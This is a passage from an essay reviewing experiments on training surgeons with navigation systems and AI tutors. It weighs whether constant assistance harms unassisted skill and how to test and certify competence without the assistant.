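The most encouraging experiment on teaching with an assistant is an older one, reported in *The effect of computer navigation on trainee learning of surgical skills* (Gofton and colleagues, 2007). The researchers taught 45 residents and senior medical students to place an artificial hip socket in a model pelvis at the correct angles. Each trainee made 30 attempts. One group placed the socket by eye, and then a teacher corrected them. The second could see the angles on a navigation screen throughout. The third placed the socket by eye and then used navigation only to correct it. The researchers tested everyone without navigation ten minutes after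 training and again about six weeks later.

Trainees who had the screen on throughout training were more accurate early on and more consistent the whole time. They became less consistent without it, but not significantly worse than the others. After six weeks, their average error in the socket's tilt was 2.5 degrees, compared with 4.3 degrees for the conventional group and 1.8 degrees for those who had checked afterwards. The groups didn't differ in the other angle.

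Contrary to the guidance hypothesis, constant navigation left trainees no worse than conventional teaching did, and slightly better on one angle. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles in physiotherapy and medical education* reports no significant difference between constant navigation and checking afterwards, either soon after training or six weeks later.

The advantage over conventional teaching is less certain than the reported *p* of less than 0.0001 suggests. If each group had 15 people, the averages and spreads give a *p* of about 0.007, so the analysis may have counted each trainee's five test attempts as separate data points. The gap of less than two degrees is also unlikely to matter to patients, because the usual safe range extends 10 degrees either side of the target.

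The trainees knew from the start that they would have to work without navigation, which may have encouraged them to study the bone as well as the screen. A trainee who expects to have navigation for their whole career has less reason to do so.

An experiment by Cobb and colleagues is weak evidence on whether training with navigation helps students operate without it. Twenty medical students each placed a guide wire in a model thigh bone by three methods in different orders, and those who had already used navigation were no better at doing it by eye. But the researchers had deliberately moved the navigated target a few millimetres so that students could reuse the same bone, which meant that students could hardly have learned the correct position from navigation.

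### AI tutors leave the operating to the trainee

A navigation screen takes over part of the trainee's task, judging the angle. An AI tutor usually measures how a trainee operates and gives feedback on what to improve. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction on learning simulated general surgical skills*, a meta-analysis, makes a similar distinction, pooling studies of guidance during surgery only if the system also gives trainees feedback to help them learn. Good results for AI tutors therefore don't show that trainees can safely learn with the ducts tinted for them.

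In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction on Learning Simulated Surgical Skills* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022), 70 medical students removed a simulated brain tumour five times. Between attempts, they got five minutes of feedback from an AI tutor, feedback from a remote instructor, or time to reflect on their own. They then did a longer, more realistic operation as a final test. They had done every practice operation themselves, so they did not lose any help in the final test.

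On a scale from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert), students taught by the AI tutor scored 0.53 points higher in the final operation than those taught by an instructor. But another AI from the same research group calculated that score, and the instructors didn't know what the score measured. Experts who watched recordings without knowing who had taught each student rated the AI group 4.63 out of 7 on average, the instructor group 4.40 and the group without feedback 3.86. None of these differences was significant, so the AI tutor may mainly have taught students to do well on the AI's measurements.

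*AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* compared students who had trained with or without an AI tutor against 14 experts. The AI curriculum made some measures of efficiency worse, according to Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*.

Giglio and colleagues tested a tutor that speaks while the student operates, so it is closer to guidance. It checks the student's movements five times a second and comments when an error has lasted more than a second. An earlier trial, *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024), compared such a tutor with human instructors, and the students with the AI learned more. But the instructors in that trial couldn't see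 the AI's data, so Giglio and colleagues compared three ways of using the data to teach 87 medical students. Some heard the AI, some heard a surgical resident read out the AI's words, and some had a resident who saw the AI's alerts but gave advice in his own words.

In the last practice attempt with feedback, students who got personalised advice from a human instructor scored 0.26 points higher than those who heard the AI, and students whose resident read out the AI's words scored 0.23 points higher. On the next attempt, with the same task and no feedback, the groups didn't differ significantly. If the trial had ended one attempt earlier, its results would have suggested that students learned more from either kind of human instruction. The group with personalised advice did score 0.20 points higher than the AI group in a final, more realistic operation, also without feedback.

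One resident gave all the personalised advice, so his skill as a teacher may explain that advantage. Because every group had feedback during practice, the trial can't show whether live feedback made students better or worse at working alone. The session lasted only 90 minutes, so the tests measured what students could do a few minutes after training.

In *Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024), 18 novice surgeons each removed gallbladders from five patients under supervision. After each operation, half of them spent 30 minutes online with a coach, reviewing an AI analysis of the video. The other half studied on their own. The number of coached surgeons who achieved the critical view of safety rose from one of nine in the first operation to seven in the fifth. Among the nine who studied alone, it rose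 from none to one. Overall performance ratings rose from 31 to 40 with coaching and from 34 to 38 without it.

The surgeons operated without AI guidance on the screen, so they had carried the lessons over to unassisted work. The trial supports this kind of coaching more than it supports AI, because the comparison group had neither a coach nor AI reports. A coach with an ordinary recording might have achieved just as much. The trial also excluded patients with acutely inflamed gallbladders, whose ducts are the hardest to recognise.

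### Fading help and help on request

The guidance hypothesis suggests reducing help as the trainee improves. A trainee could see tinted ducts in every operation at first, then in every second one, then in none. If mistakes increased, the teacher could bring the tint back for a while. To protect patients, the supervising surgeon could keep the tint on a separate screen and step in before a dangerous cut.

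None of the surgical experiments described here compared gradually withdrawing help with providing it constantly. Gofton's experiment comes closest to testing an alternative, because one group had to place the socket before seeing the navigation screen. Those trainees got full practice at judging the angle and still learned how far off they had been. Their errors six weeks later were the smallest in the experiment, though not significantly smaller than those of trainees who had constant navigation. Keeping the tint off until a trainee has pointed to the duct would work the same way.

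Trainees could also choose when to see the tint. They could then think first, and their teacher could use a record of their requests to see what they still find difficult. But a trainee who has confidently mistaken the common bile duct for the cystic duct won't ask, and one who dislikes uncertainty may ask every time. The supervisor therefore needs to be able to turn the tint on unasked, and trainees may need a limit on how often they can use it.

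### Certifying unassisted competence

Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, argue that training programmes should explicitly measure how well trainees operate without assistance. They want simulations in which navigation fails, the AI gives incorrect prompts, or its output conflicts with what the surgeon finds. They acknowledge that nobody has established that AI erodes manual skill in cardiac surgery, so these tests would be a precaution.

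Manzey and colleagues pointed out that if training with navigated control did make surgeons dependent on it, hospitals should certify them to operate only where the system is available. This restriction would keep them from operating in hospitals without it, but wouldn't help if the tracking failed during an operation.

Counting injuries in a few simulated operations would be a poor test. A trainee who injures a structure in 10% of unassisted operations has a 59% chance of completing five without an injury. A trainee would need to complete 29 in a row without an injury to show with 95% confidence that their injury rate is below 10%.

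Recognition is easier to test because a trainee can judge many clips in an hour. Suppose a hospital wants trainees to identify the duct correctly 90% of the time and sets a pass mark of 43 out of 50 clips. About 88% of trainees at that standard would pass, but so would 19% of those who are right only 80% of the time. With 100 clips and a pass mark of 86, 93% of the better trainees and 8% of the weaker ones would pass. Trainees would still need to complete some supervised operations without the assistant, since clips don't test whether they can expose the duct.

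The test should come some weeks after the last assisted practice, because trainees may do well immediately afterwards and forget later. It should also include inflamed gallbladders and unusual ducts, so that trainees can't pass just by remembering where the duct normally lies.
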